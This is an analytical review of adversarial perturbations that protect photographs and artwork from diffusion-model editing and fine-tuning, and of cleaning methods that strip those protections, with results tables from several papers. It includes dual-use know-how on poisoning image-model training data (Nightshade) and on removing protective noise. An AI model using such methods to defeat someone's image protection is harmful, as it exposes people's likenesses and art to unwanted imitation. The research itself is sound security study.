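Stopping personalization usually takes more distortion than spoiling one edit. Changing a face photograph by at most 2/255 did nearly half as much damage to an already trained model's edits as changing it by up to 16/255. When someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the protected photographs, even the strongest method in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* had no effect at 2/255 and needed about 8/255 for most of its benefit. At 8/255, people who see the original next to the protected copy can often tell which is which.

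### Why fine-tuning is harder to disrupt

When a stranger runs DreamBooth on protected photographs, the training lowers the same error that the perturbation is designed to raise. The perturbation has to keep working after perhaps 1,000 weight updates that fit the model to the perturbed photographs.

The owner also has to guess at the stranger's choices, including the base model, the rare word that stands for the person, the training caption and the later prompts. The stranger may have some unprotected photographs, such as old posts or pictures that friends uploaded.

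DreamBooth trains the denoiser and sometimes the text encoder, but it normally leaves the image encoder unchanged. This helps the photograph's owner, because a perturbation that shifts the photograph's latent keeps it shifted however long the training runs.

### A perturbation computed inside a training loop

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote the task as two nested optimizations. Let $x_i$ be the photographs, $\delta_i$ their perturbations, $\theta$ the generator's weights and $L$ the denoising loss. DreamBooth's own loss, $L_{DB}$, adds a term that keeps the model able to draw other people. The owner wants

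$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i L(\theta^*,x_i)\qquad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L_{DB}(\theta,x_i+\delta_i)$$

with every $\delta_i$ inside the budget. The right-hand side is the stranger's training on the protected photographs. The left-hand side asks that the resulting model be bad at reconstructing the clean ones.

Solving this exactly would mean fine-tuning a new model for every candidate perturbation. Anti-DreamBooth approximates it by alternating between the perturbation and a surrogate, a stand-in for the stranger's model. Each round has three steps:

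1. Copy the surrogate and briefly fine-tune the copy on clean photographs of the person.
2. Run PGD against the copy to raise its denoising loss on the protected photographs.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs.

The surrogate therefore learns from perturbed images, as the stranger's model will. A simpler version trains one surrogate on clean photographs and never updates it. The alternating method did better on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, where 63% of the generated pictures contained no detectable face, compared with 56% for the simpler version. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the simpler version was slightly ahead, with 34% against 31%. The simpler version also took two minutes instead of five.

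### Anti-DreamBooth's budget sweep

For the main tests, Le and colleagues chose 50 people from each collection and protected four photographs of each person. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of four and generated 30 pictures per prompt. They then used a face-recognition network to compare each generated face with the person's clean photographs. The identity score is the cosine similarity between the two, and it excludes pictures in which a detector found no face.

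The sweep used VGGFace2 and assumed that the owner knew the base model and the training caption. Its budgets are decimals on the program's own colour scale. Programs use different scales, so the typical change in the table, calculated from PSNR, is easier to compare with other studies.

| Budget | Typical change | LPIPS of protected photograph | No face detected | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
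| None | – | – | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 levels | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 3.1 levels | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 levels | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 9.3 levels | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 12.8 levels | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 |

At a budget of 0.01, the perturbation is nearly invisible and the person remains recognizable in the generated pictures. The quality of those pictures does fall, and their BRISQUE score, which rises as quality worsens, goes from 15.6 to 33.0. Most of the loss of identity comes between 0.01 and 0.05, where the LPIPS of the protected photograph rises from 0.01 to 0.21. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 removes the face from another 17% of the generated pictures and more than doubles LPIPS.

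The table probably overstates how well the method works, because VGGFace2 was the easier collection to protect. At 0.05 on CelebA-HQ, the identity score fell only from 0.68 to 0.50, and the detector still found a face in 69% of the pictures.

Le and colleagues also mixed protected and clean photographs, keeping the total at four.

| Protected | Clean | No face detected | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|
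| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

A single clean photograph in the training set restores a third of the lost identity score, and two restore two thirds. Le and colleagues describe the protection as still effective when half the photographs are clean. That seems generous, since 71% of the pictures the model then generates have a detectable face, and their identity score is not far below the unprotected level. For someone with years of unprotected pictures online, the clean photographs may matter more than the size of the perturbation.

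### Prompts the owner didn't foresee

Anti-DreamBooth computes its perturbation with one caption, "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare word that identifies the person. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (Wan, Song and colleagues, 2024) argued that such perturbations fail when someone uses a different prompt. Its method computes the perturbation against a distribution of prompts.

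It starts from the text vector $c_0$ of a reference caption and adjusts it until the denoiser's error on the photograph is as low as possible. The adjusted vector $\hat c$ is the centre of the cloud. The spread depends on how much the error $L$ differs between the two vectors:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lVert c_0-\hat c\rVert^2}{2\,\big(L(c_0)-L(\hat c)\big)}$$

If the error hardly changes over that distance, many other prompts probably describe the photograph about as well, so the cloud is wide. Each PGD step then draws a random vector from the cloud and uses it instead of the fixed caption. The formula gives the cloud the same spread in every direction, although the text vectors have tens of thousands of dimensions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the random vectors may not match any meaningful sentence.

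They tested ten prompts per collection, at a budget of 0.05. On CelebA-HQ, the average CLIP similarity between generated and real pictures was 0.784 without protection, 0.637 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.554 with their method. With the training prompt alone, both methods produced 68% of pictures without a detectable face, and the identity scores were 0.34 and 0.33. Their method's advantage therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar prompts.

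Their claim that older perturbations become futile on a new prompt is too strong. In their results, Anti-DreamBooth worsened BRISQUE for all nine unfamiliar prompts, by 1 to 14 points, compared with 19 for the familiar one. Le and colleagues had also tested "a dslr portrait of sks person", which was not used to compute the perturbation, and the share of pictures without a detectable face still rose from 21% to 76%. But that prompt is close to the original caption, and prompts that ask for another style, such as "a cyberpunk style photo", were harder to disrupt.

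Wan and colleagues varied the budget as well. These scores are for paintings, and the last two columns are CLIP similarities.

| Budget | FID | Similarity to the real paintings | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 0.772 | 0.352 |
| 0.01 | 263 | 0.719 | 0.315 |
| 0.03 | 335 | 0.663 | 0.290 |
| 0.05 | 448 | 0.564 | 0.265 |
| 0.10 | 499 | 0.491 | 0.209 |
| 0.15 | 513 | 0.421 | 0.172 |

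FID rises steeply until the perturbation budget reaches 0.05 and then levels off, which supports the choice of that value. Similarity to the real paintings keeps falling beyond 0.05, and only 59% of its total drop has happened by then. An artist who wants to hide a style might therefore still gain from a larger budget, though it would damage the painting more visibly.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2023, avoids both the nested optimization and the cap on each colour value. It first chooses a style unlike the artist's and uses a style-transfer program to repaint the artwork in it. Call the repainted version $x_{\text{style}}$. Glaze then perturbs the original so that an image encoder $\Phi$ gives it nearly the same features:

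$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_{\text{style}})\big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that stays at zero until LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, exceeds the limit $p$, and then grows. A single colour value can therefore change a lot if the picture's texture hides the change. A generator trained on the perturbed images receives features of the wrong style paired with the artist's name. Fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged, so the method doesn't need to predict how training will change the generator's weights.

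The Glaze paper usually limits distortion to an LPIPS of 0.05. In Anti-DreamBooth's sweep, that would fall between the perturbation budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, below the level at which the face protection became strong. The comparison is rough, because LPIPS depends on the network used to compute it, and copying a style is a different task from copying a face.

Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues published in 2024, targets the training of a general model instead of its personalization. It aims to change what the model draws for an ordinary word. To turn "dog" into a cat, for example, the attacker takes accurately captioned photographs of dogs and generates pictures of cats. The attacker then perturbs each dog photograph so that its features match those of a cat picture, again within an LPIPS limit. The caption still matches what a person sees in the image, but a model that trains on enough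 of these pairs learns to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

The size of such an attack depends on both the distortion in each image and the number of poisoned images. Shan and colleagues used an LPIPS limit of about 0.07 and report that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one prompt in SDXL. So few images can have an effect because they compete mainly with other images of the same concept, and most concepts appear in only a small share of the hundreds of millions of images used to train a large generator. The SDXL experiments continued the training of an existing model, so they don't show that 100 images would still work among everything a company collects to train a new one.

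This also helps explain why Nightshade can work when only a minority of images are altered, while Anti-DreamBooth is weakened if one photograph in four is clean. All of Nightshade's images for a concept push the model towards the same wrong answer. Anti-DreamBooth only raises the error, and the direction of that error can differ between photographs.

### Protection at a budget people can't easily see

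*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, July 2025) presents a method designed to work with a budget of 4/255. The method concentrates on the middle block of the denoiser's U-Net, whose features researchers call the h-space. Changing these features tends to alter a picture's meaning, such as a person's expression, more than its fine texture.

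The perturbation still changes pixels. As in Anti-DreamBooth, the program alternates between training a surrogate and running PGD on the photograph, but it trains only the surrogate's middle block, which has 97 million parameters. A smaller variant trains only the block's keys and values, the 5.2 million parameters that connect the prompt's words to the picture. The idea is that personalization relies on those connections to attach a new word to a face.

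On photographs of ten celebrities, the smaller variant did slightly better. After LoRA fine-tuning, the identity score was 0.69 without protection and 0.51 with it. The best older method in the comparison lowered the score to 0.55, while AdvDM raised it to 0.76. The detector still found a face in 90% of the pictures, so at 4/255 the perturbation makes the likeness worse but rarely prevents the model from generating a portrait.

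Xu and colleagues also measured when the noise becomes visible. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of original and protected photographs, side by side, and asked which had been altered or whether the two were the same.

| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% |
| 8/255 | 61% |
| 16/255 | 88% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 35% score as chance, since there were three possible answers, and conclude that the noise at 4/255 is indistinguishable. That doesn't quite follow, because every pair contained an altered photograph, so volunteers who saw no difference and said so were always wrong. If nobody could see the noise and everyone answered honestly, the score would have been near zero. The 35% may come from guessing, or the noise may have been visible in some pairs. Noise is harder to notice on social media than in this test, though, because people scrolling there don't have the original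 for comparison.

### Replacing the search with a trained network

The methods described so far search for a new perturbation for each photograph or set of photographs. Two recent methods train a network once and then apply it to any picture.

*Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Gokhale and Lokhande, October 2025) alters a photograph's latent instead of adding a pattern to its pixels. The program encodes the photograph and runs the diffusion process backwards until the latent resembles noise. A network with only 145,000 parameters shifts that noise slightly, and a diffusion model turns it back into a photograph. During training, the small network learns to raise the loss of a personalization model, with a penalty when the new photograph differs too much from the old one.

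The denoiser pulls the shifted latent back towards an ordinary picture. Hundreds of denoising steps remove the protection, but a single step lowers the picture's quality, so Devulapally and colleagues settled on four, which take less than 0.2 seconds per image.

At a budget of 10/255, they report a PSNR of 42.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels. Four older methods scored 32 to 33 dB. The reported result is surprisingly close to the original for a picture that has passed through an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder, so it needs an independent check. Larger budgets brought steady but modest gains. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 lowered the similarity between generated and real subjects from 0.70 to 0.47.

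*Fast and Strong Image Protection*, from November 2026, combines a trained network with a new objective. Let $r=\hat n-n$ be the error in the denoiser's prediction of the noise. The gradient that updates the stranger's model is proportional to this error, whichever weights the stranger decides to train. The method picks one target image, computes its average error $r_t$ once, and pushes the error $r_p$ of every protected photograph in the same direction by maximizing

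$$\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

The model then learns during fine-tuning to correct one consistent error, and applies this correction to every image it generates. Simply making $r_p$ match $r_t$ works badly because it can also reduce the error, which helps the person fine-tuning the model. At 8/255, faces were slightly more recognizable with this method than with no protection. The same problem may explain why Anti-DreamBooth's targeted variants, which pull the model's output towards one image, had almost no effect.

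The paper varied the budget with this objective, using an ordinary 100-step search on each image. The face score is the share of pictures with a detectable face multiplied by the identity score. The style score measures similarity to an artist's work. Lower is better for both scores.

| Budget | Face score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| 2/255 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| 4/255 | 0.338 | 0.398 |
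| 8/255 | 0.134 | 0.248 |
| 12/255 | 0.069 | 0.157 |
| 16/255 | 0.035 | 0.133 |

For faces, a perturbation of 4/255 gives 18% of the total benefit, and 8/255 gives 73%. For styles, the figures are 6% and 59%. Most of the benefit therefore comes between 4/255 and 8/255, the range over which Xu and colleagues' volunteers went from 35% to 61% correct answers. The two studies used different perturbations, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that it is hard to protect images strongly against fine-tuning while keeping the noise invisible.

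To avoid the search, the researchers trained a diffusion model to generate perturbations. They trained it first to imitate the search's results, then on the objective itself. The model protects a photograph in 50 denoising steps, which take about one second. A single pattern shared by all images did much worse than perturbations made for each image, with an identity score of 0.222 against 0.118 (lower is better). Against a fixed editor, a shared pattern had worked about as well as perturbations made for each image.

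### Budget, speed and protection compared

*Fast and Strong Image Protection* also provides the fairest comparison, because it tested every method the same way and with the same budget of 12/255. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on protected CelebA-HQ faces of 20 people and paintings by 20 artists. MetaCloak trains several surrogate models and optimizes its perturbation under random changes to the image, while RID is an earlier network that produces its perturbation in one pass. The last row shows the paper's new generator with its perturbation scaled down.

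| Method | Time per image | LPIPS of protected face | No face detected | Identity score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5% | 0.454 | 0.379 |
| RID | 0.3 s | 0.219 | 5.0% | 0.380 | 0.374 |
| MetaCloak | 28 min | 0.240 | 3.4% | 0.343 | 0.330 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92 s | 0.221 | 5.0% | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 4.3 s | 0.226 | 15.9% | 0.175 | 0.254 |
| New generator | 1.0 s | 0.244 | 39.4% | 0.106 | 0.156 |
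| New generator, scaled down | 1.0 s | 0.191 | 26.6% | 0.119 | 0.207 |

The new generator gives the best protection at either strength, and its scaled-down version is also less visible than the other methods in the table. PhotoGuard's result is more surprising, because its encoder attack doesn't account for fine-tuning yet clearly beat Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak, which simulate it. This is probably because the person fine-tuning the model trains the denoiser but not the encoder, so the latent stays displaced.

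Because the perturbations depend on the encoder, they can protect less well when the stranger uses a model with a different one. Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept most of their effect on version 2.1. On SDXL, which has a different encoder, the face score, which protection should lower, was 0.662 for unprotected images. PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and the other older methods scored 0.685 or more, so they gave no protection. The new generator lowered the score to 0.461, which is still above the 0.406 for unprotected faces on version 1.5.

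The remaining methods appear only in their own papers' tests. In the table below, each arrow leads from unprotected to protected photographs.

| Study | Budget | Time | No face detected | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 0.05 | 5 min per set | 7% → 63% | 0.63 → 0.33 |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.05 | 5 min per set | 1% → 68% | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| Xu and colleagues | 4/255 | – | 0.5% → 10% | 0.69 → 0.51 |
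| Devulapally and colleagues | 10/255 | under 0.2 s per image | – → 82% | – → 0.58 |
| *Fast and Strong Image Protection* | 12/255 | 1 s per image | 2.5% → 39% | 0.45 → 0.11 |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because they were tested differently. Devulapally and colleagues scored their pictures after an attempt to clean the photographs, and they used Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the subject without changing the generator's weights. Even for a single method, Anti-DreamBooth, results varied widely between tests. It removed the face from 63% of pictures in its own sweep, 31% on CelebA-HQ in the same paper, and 5% in the 2026 comparison, which also used CelebA-HQ but fine-tuned a different base model with LoRA.

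## Tests of whether the perturbation survives image processing

Most protective perturbations lose much of their effect when someone processes the image before editing it or training on it. JPEG compression does little to weaken perturbations of 16/255, but denoising the pixels with a diffusion model can remove most of their effect. Two newer protections survive processing better, but their developers didn't test them against cleaning methods designed to remove them.

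### The owner has to move first

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues point out in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) that the owner of a photograph gets only one chance to protect it. Anyone who downloads it can try to remove the perturbation, check the result and try another method, including methods that didn't exist when the owner posted the photograph.

In research on image classifiers, the defender usually chooses a method for cleaning incoming images first, and an attacker who knows the method can then compute a perturbation that survives it. This cleaning, called purification, often proved a weak defence for classifiers. *BlurGuard* explains that it becomes a strong attack on protected photographs because it happens last, when the protector can no longer adjust the perturbation.

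As before, let $g$ be the processing after release and $F$ the unwanted system. The owner's problem is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{g}\;\text{damage}\big(F(g(x+\delta))\big)$$

The owner chooses the perturbation $\delta$, and someone who later uses the image can choose the processing that most reduces the perturbation's effect. A test with only one kind of processing therefore gives an upper limit on how well the protection would work against someone who can choose among several.

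### Compression, cropping and denoising

Xue and Chen compared several kinds of processing in 2024. They protected 400 images at 16/255, processed them, edited them with SDEdit, and calculated the FID between the edits and the original images. Unprotected images scored 166 in this test, so its scores can't be compared with the lower ones in their budget experiment.

| Processing before the edit | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist | Share of Mist's damage removed |
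|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 | – |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 | 351 | 10% |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 | 289 | 40% |
| Smoothing filter | 243 | 266 | 282 | 44% |
| Latent diffusion model | 300 | 385 | 380 | −4% |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 | 230 | 69% |

JPEG describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each, usually most heavily for the finest patterns. This rounding can erase a perturbation that is faint and fine enough. Xue and Chen used the compression level from a 2023 study that had found JPEG effective, but in their test JPEG removed only a tenth of Mist's damage and almost none of AdvDM's. *BlurGuard*'s claim that techniques as simple as JPEG easily reverse these perturbations is too strong for these results.

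Cropping and resizing worked better. Resizing recalculates every pixel from its neighbours, which probably disrupts the perturbation that PGD had fitted to the encoder.

The last two rows use diffusion models to clean the image. Both add some noise and then denoise the image, which is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. The latent diffusion model made the results slightly worse. It has to encode the image first, and Xue and Chen note that these perturbations transfer well between latent models. GrIDPure applies a pixel-space model to overlapping patches of the image and removed more than two thirds of Mist's damage. Xue and Chen's own method, PDM-Pure, uses DeepFloyd IF, a stronger pixel-space model. On images perturbed with AdvDM, it lowered FID to 161, slightly below the score for unprotected images.

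### What a partial recovery means

GrIDPure lowers Mist's FID from 372 to 230, removing 69% of the increase the perturbation caused. FID is calculated over the whole collection, so a score of 230 could come from slight flaws in every picture or severe flaws in some. The 69% therefore can't be read as the share of edits that become usable.

Xue and Chen also don't report how unprotected images score after the same processing. Cropping changes the composition and a denoiser can redraw details, so either might raise FID even without a perturbation. Part of the gap between 230 and 166 may be damage from the cleaning, in which case the percentage understates how much of the perturbation's effect GrIDPure removes.

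A partial recovery can be as bad for the owner as a full one, because someone who wants to edit a photograph needs only one good result and can clean it in several ways and keep the best. A cleaning method that fails on most photographs could also still be useful for fine-tuning, since one clean photograph among four restored a third of the lost identity score in the Anti-DreamBooth experiments.

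### Cleaning photographs before fine-tuning

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cleaned protected photographs and then ran DreamBooth on them. They tested Anti-DreamBooth and three of its successors. SimAC chooses the noise levels at which a perturbation is most effective, DisDiff disrupts the link between the prompt and the picture, and HF-ADB puts stronger changes into fine detail. All four methods had a budget of 0.05.

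The researchers cleaned the photographs with standard filters that smooth texture but keep edges, with GrIDPure, and with DiffPure, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole image and removes it with a pixel-space model. The table gives the identity score of the generated faces, which was 0.69 without protection.

| Protection | No cleaning | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
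| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The filters, which need no machine learning, returned the identity score to its unprotected level for SimAC and DisDiff. Anti-DreamBooth was the most resistant, but the filters still restored about half of the lost identity score, and GrIDPure restored 90%. Cleaning had a larger effect with a prompt that asked for a portrait in the style of a professional camera. For Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and DisDiff, 87% to 100% of the pictures had no detectable face before cleaning and 13% to 30% had none afterwards, compared with 13% without protection.

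Image quality didn't always recover when the likeness did. After GrIDPure, the BRISQUE scores for those three protections were between 35 and 46, compared with 7 for unprotected photographs. This loss of quality helps the person in a fake little if they are still recognizable.

The table covers one person, with 30 generated pictures per prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated the SimAC test on a second person and found the same pattern, with the score rising from 0.48 to 0.73 after DiffPure. They argue against averaging over people because scores vary so much from person to person, but that is a reason to test more people. The direction of the result is convincing because it recurs across the three protections and all the cleaning methods, though the exact sizes of the changes are much less certain.

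A perturbation can survive cleaning and still give little protection. The fine ripples that HF-ADB adds to an image often remained after cleaning, but they had barely lowered the identity score even before it. When the researchers combined HF-ADB with SimAC, the face was well protected at first, but the protection failed once DiffPure cleaned the image.

### Training a network to remove one particular protection

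Unlike these cleaning methods, LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, uses knowledge of the protection. Developers have to release a protection tool for artists to use it, which means anyone else can run it too. An attacker can run the tool on thousands of ordinary pictures, keep the originals, and train a network on the pairs. The network learns to extract the perturbation from an image so that a program can subtract it.

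An unprotected image should give an almost blank result, so the network can also detect whether an image is protected. LightShed recognized Nightshade-treated images with a reported accuracy of 99.98%. If it made errors on ordinary images at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 200 in a million.

Detecting the misleading pictures is enough to defeat Nightshade's purpose, because a company can then leave them out of its training data. An artist who mainly wants to keep their work out of that data might be content with this result.

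Keeping the code secret would not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker needs only the program's inputs and outputs. The owner could vary the perturbation, but the attacker can include the variations in the training pairs.

### General image models as cleaners

Pleimling and colleagues argue that such specialized tools are no longer necessary. They prompted ordinary image-to-image models to remove the noise from protected pictures, without specifying which protection was present. Their eight case studies cover six protections. Four of the studies test a protection directly, and the other four compare this approach with specialized removal methods. Three of those comparisons use pictures protected with Mist.

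The table shows the results with FLUX, an open generator.

| Protection | Purpose | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Stop a GAN from altering a face | Reconstructions that match the person | 0% | 76% |
| Mist | Prevent style imitation | Pictures with Van Gogh among the top three predicted styles | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN | Trace images used in training | Generated pictures traced | 100% | 2% |
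| PRC | Mark generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| VINE | Mark existing images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |
| Tree-Ring | Mark generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 79% |

The last four rows are only indirect evidence about protective perturbations because they cover watermarks and tracing marks, which have to remain detectable rather than keep disrupting a model.

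UnGANable makes a GAN-based editor find the wrong internal code for a face. Its perturbation changed a typical colour value by about 6 levels in this test. The 76% is only 13 points above the result for simple blurring, which restored 63% of the faces. Stable Diffusion 3 did best, at 78%, but that figure is for the best of the eight prompts Pleimling and colleagues tried. With the other prompts, its success rate was as low as 63%, the same as blurring.

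For Mist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 cleaned Van Gogh paintings. INSIGHT, a specialized method, reached 48% on the same measure, well below FLUX. They give no figure for a model trained on unprotected paintings, so we don't know what share of the style the cleaning recovered. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% of the pictures. FLUX also seems to have partly repainted the training images, since their PSNR relative to the originals fell from 25.9 to 19.6 dB.

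Pleimling and colleagues conclude that latent-space models remove protection better than pixel-space models, but Xue and Chen found the opposite. Xue and Chen's latent cleaner was a poor test of newer models because the perturbations had targeted encoders like its own, and FLUX has a different encoder. Pleimling and colleagues used an older method, DiffPure, as their pixel-space cleaner and didn't test PDM-Pure. In their results, DiffPure left 28% of the PRC watermarks detectable, compared with 88% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 26% for FLUX. A model's quality and its relation to the perturbation's target seem to matter more than whether it works in latent or pixel space.

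The researchers also asked people to compare generated pictures. They protected photographs of cats with Mist, cleaned them in different ways, and had Stable Diffusion learn a new word from each group of five photographs. In the first study, 15 participants compared the resulting pictures with ones generated from unprotected photographs. After cleaning with OpenAI's GPT Image 1, participants judged that more than 80% of the pictures matched the prompt better than those from unprotected photographs. After cleaning with LightShed, they preferred the unprotected version more than 85% of the time. In a second study with six participants, GPT Image 1 also did better than LightShed and Noisy Upscaling, a cleaning method from a 2024 user study of style imitation.

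This is good evidence that GPT Image 1 produces attractive training pictures, but weak evidence that it defeats Mist. Participants showed no significant preference between pictures from unprotected photographs and pictures from uncleaned Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have done little visible harm for the cleaning to repair. Cats are also a poor stand-in for an artist's style, because a model that redraws a cat well may still lose the style an imitator wants to copy.

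### Adapting the model instead of the image

Someone who runs their own generator can retrain the encoder without altering the protected image. Peng and colleagues traced the damage to the displaced latent and designed contrastive adversarial training (CAT) to move it back.

Let $\mathcal D$ be the decoder. When an encoder misreads a protected image $\tilde x$, decoding the result gives a picture that differs from $\tilde x$. The training minimizes that difference:

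$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\big\lVert \mathcal D(\mathcal E(\tilde x))-\tilde x\big\rVert^2$$

The formula uses only the protected image, so the attacker doesn't need the original. The retrained encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the perturbation as a faint pattern instead of turning it into a large distortion. Training changes only small sets of added weights, which limits how much it worsens the model's handling of ordinary images.

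In tests on the same nine protection methods, the adapted encoder moved the latents back towards those of the clean photographs. Peng and colleagues report that this made the protections much less effective. They also argue that retraining avoids two problems with purification, which takes a lot of computation for each image and can change its content.

This approach is harder for the owner to counter than an image filter, because the perturbation can remain intact and still have no effect. It also uses some knowledge of the protection, since the model trains on images that contain it. But only people who can change the model can use this approach. Users of a commercial service can only process the image, and separate tests on those services cover processed images meant to trigger a refusal.

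### Trying to anticipate the cleaning

An owner who knows how a stranger might clean an image can include that step when computing the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this for UnGANable by cleaning the image with SDXL after each update of the perturbation and continuing from the cleaned version. Their cleaning attack still worked on 83% of the 17 faces on which it had worked before. The optimization made almost no progress after the first few rounds. A similar attempt with SIREN also failed, and cleaning still reduced detection from 99% to zero.

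The researchers take this as a sign that resistant perturbations are difficult to make. The evidence is limited, because they adapted two existing methods and tested one of them on very few images, but Yang and colleagues give two reasons to expect difficulty. The first is that PGD needs a lot of memory, because its gradient must pass back through every cleaning step. Five steps of a small purification model already took 25 GB. The second is that purification is random. When they purified the same photograph repeatedly, the results differed from one another far more than the protected photograph differed from the original, so a precisely shaped pattern is unlikely to survive intact.

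For AntiPure, they therefore gave up on carrying a perturbation through the purifier and attacked the purifier instead. With $g$ for purification, the aim is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\lVert g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big\rVert_\infty$$

When a stranger purifies the photograph, the process damages it, and a model fine-tuned on the result learns the damage. Causing this damage directly is hard because the purifier has no encoder to exploit, its weights are fixed, and it works only at low noise levels, where it can change fine texture but not the overall structure.

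AntiPure adds two terms to the usual denoising loss. One encourages the purifier to put too much fine detail into each small patch of its estimate of the clean image. The other tries to confuse the purifier about how noisy its input is. If $t$ is the correct noise step and $t'$ a much later one, PGD raises

$$-\big\lVert \hat n(x_t,t')-\hat n(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2$$

so that the denoiser makes nearly the same prediction for both.

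The perturbation budget was 16/255 on a colour scale from −1 to 1, or 8 of the usual 255 levels. Yang and colleagues cleaned the photographs with GrIDPure and ran DreamBooth. On CelebA-HQ, unprotected, uncleaned photographs gave an FID of 37 and an identity score of 0.69.

| Purification steps | Anti-DreamBooth, FID | Anti-DreamBooth, identity | AntiPure, FID | AntiPure, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
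| 10 | 125 | 0.60 | 54 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 85 | 0.64 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 81 | 0.65 | 69 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 77 | 0.64 | 78 | 0.60 |

More cleaning weakens Anti-DreamBooth but strengthens AntiPure, so someone who cleans AntiPure-protected photographs more thoroughly gets a worse result. In a separate test, cropping and enlarging the protected photographs also increased the damage, raising the share of pictures without a detectable face from 5% to 34%.

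The table lacks a row for unprotected photographs after the same cleaning. Repeated purification can damage a clean photograph, and that damage might also grow with the number of steps. The comparison with Anti-DreamBooth partly makes up for the missing row, because both sets of photographs went through the same process. After 40 steps, their identity scores differ by 0.04, and their FID scores are almost the same.

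With AntiPure, at least nine in ten pictures in the table still contain a detectable face. Yang and colleagues aim to leave visible blemishes that help people recognize a fake, rather than hide the person. They computed the perturbation with full access to the purification model used in the test, so the obvious next test would use a different purifier. They call AntiPure a diagnostic method and leave better transfer to unknown purifiers for later work.

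### Making the perturbation look like part of the picture

BlurGuard is based on the idea that cleaning programs detect whatever doesn't belong in a natural image. In photographs, the power of a pattern falls roughly with the inverse square of its frequency, so fine patterns have little power. Ordinary perturbations contain a lot of fine noise, which a program can easily separate from the photograph even though a person may not see it.

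*BlurGuard* therefore blurs the perturbation before adding it. A segmentation program divides the image into regions, and the method chooses a separate amount of blur $\sigma_r$ for each region $r$. With $M_r$ for a mask that selects the region and $\mathcal G$ for the blur,

$$\tilde x=x+\sum_r M_r\odot\mathcal G(\delta;\sigma_r)$$

The method first chooses the blur by comparing the power $P_b$ of the original and the protected image in each frequency band $b$, and reducing the largest difference:

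$$\max_b\left|\log\frac{P_b(\tilde x)}{P_b(x)}\right|$$

It then keeps the blur fixed and uses gradient steps to find the perturbation, combining PhotoGuard's encoder objective with a penalty on the same difference in power. It treats regions separately because a textured region can hide finer noise than a smooth one.

The researchers tested seven cleaning methods, including JPEG, GrIDPure and PDM-Pure, on 80 images edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every perturbation had a budget of 16/255. For each image, they counted only the method that left the least protection, which makes this a harder test than using any single method. FID here measures how much the edits differ from edits of the unprotected images, so a higher FID means stronger protection.

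| Protection | FID before cleaning | FID after the most effective cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

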